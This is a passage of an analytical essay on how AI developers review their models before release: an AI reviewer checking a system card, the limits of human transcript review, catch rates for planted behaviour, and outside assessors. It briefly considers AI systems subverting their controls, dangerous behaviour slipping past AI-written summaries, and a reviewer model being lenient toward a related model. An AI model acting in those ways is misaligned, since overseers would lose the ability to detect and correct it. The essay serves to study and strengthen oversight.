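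The published review ends with the sentence "We made revisions in response to this review." Anthropic presents the whole text as Mythos 5's suggested report, but staff would have made any such revisions after Mythos 5 wrote it. Mythos 5 may have written the sentence on the assumption that staff would make changes, or someone may have added it later. Anthropic's reply doesn't list any revisions. The sentence could well be true, but readers can't tell who is vouching for it.

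### A reviewer from the same developer

Mythos 5 did more than approve the draft. It found two shortfalls, both mainly about what the draft left out or played down, which someone who only checked the draft's claims would have missed. The review is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic published roughly what its staff believed about Opus 5.

The review by Mythos 5 is much weaker evidence that the staff were right. Mythos 5 compared the draft with what staff had said on Slack, and their understanding of the training came largely from summaries by Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 overlooked a dangerous behaviour, it could be missing from the summaries, the discussion, the draft and the review, and all four would still be consistent with one another.

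Models from one developer probably share some blind spots, because the company is likely to train them on similar data with similar methods. A reviewer might also be lenient toward a related model. Mythos 5 did report two shortfalls, but this doesn't rule out leniency, since even a lenient reviewer would probably mention something.

A model from another company would share fewer of these blind spots, but Anthropic would have to let a competitor's software read its internal discussions. Anthropic could more easily test its own reviewer. Staff could remove a known concern from a copy of the draft and see whether Mythos 5 flags the omission, then repeat this with 20 different concerns. They could also hide invented transcripts of dangerous behaviour among the 1.5 million and measure how many reach the final summary. Until Anthropic publishes a catch rate for either step, outsiders can't know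 how much a clean review should reassure them.

### Whether human review keeps pace

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from March 2026, considers whether people can still oversee AI research as AI systems do more of it. It proposes that companies track measures such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them.

Anthropic reports that, for Opus 5, experts manually reviewed hundreds of transcripts, while its tests generated tens of thousands and its tools summarised about 1.5 million. If experts read 500 transcripts for each release and the total doubled every time, the share they read would fall to one-sixteenth of its current level after four more releases.

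That fall matters little for common problems, which a random sample of 500 would still measure well, but it matters much more for rare ones. If people read 400 random transcripts and found no dangerous behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (three divided by 400, a standard approximation for a 95% limit). In 1.5 million episodes, that would be more than 11,000 cases. If the company trained on twice as many episodes, there could be more than 22,000 cases even with the same sample result.

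The share of transcripts that people read is therefore a poor measure by itself. The following measures would be more useful, but Anthropic's account of the training review includes hardly any of them.

| Measure | What it would show | In the account of the Opus 5 training review |
|---|---|---|
| Hours people spent on raw transcripts | Whether human attention grows with AI output | Not given |
| Share of AI findings that a person traced to a transcript | Whether people check the summaries | A person examined "noteworthy claims", number not given |
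| Catch rate for planted behaviour | Whether the summaries preserve what matters | Not given |
| Findings that delayed or changed the release | Whether the review has any power | Not given |

Like an override rate, the last measure is hard to interpret without the catch rate.

### Outside assessors and unpublished memos

Outsiders could help check the evidence if they can see it and are free to report what they find. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had only part of that freedom when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI reviewed the report under an informal understanding that it would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions as a result (METR, 2026). But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to regard the evaluation as robust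 formal oversight, though it considered the evaluation an excellent step forward.

OpenAI has since gone further. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announces that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. An assessor on site could, in principle, trace a claim in a Capabilities Report back to the transcripts, which nobody can do with a published system card. How much this is worth to the public depends on whether assessors can publish findings that OpenAI would rather keep private.

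Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the memos its leaders read before approving a release, or says how much of those memos AI wrote. OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning internally. Its employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, within limits, so even an employee who doubts a decision may have to judge it from a summary. OpenAI publishes the reasoning for major releases, but may redact or summarise it. It doesn't publish how often its leadership rejects the group's advice, which would be a rough override rate for its most consequential decisions.

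It would be more useful for a developer to list the ten or so claims on which it based a release decision, with the name of the person who traced each one back to the original evidence, than to report how much of the memo AI wrote. The AI-written share could mislead, because a memo that AI drafted from raw test results and an engineer then checked line by line may well be safer to rely on than one that an executive typed herself after reading only AI summaries.
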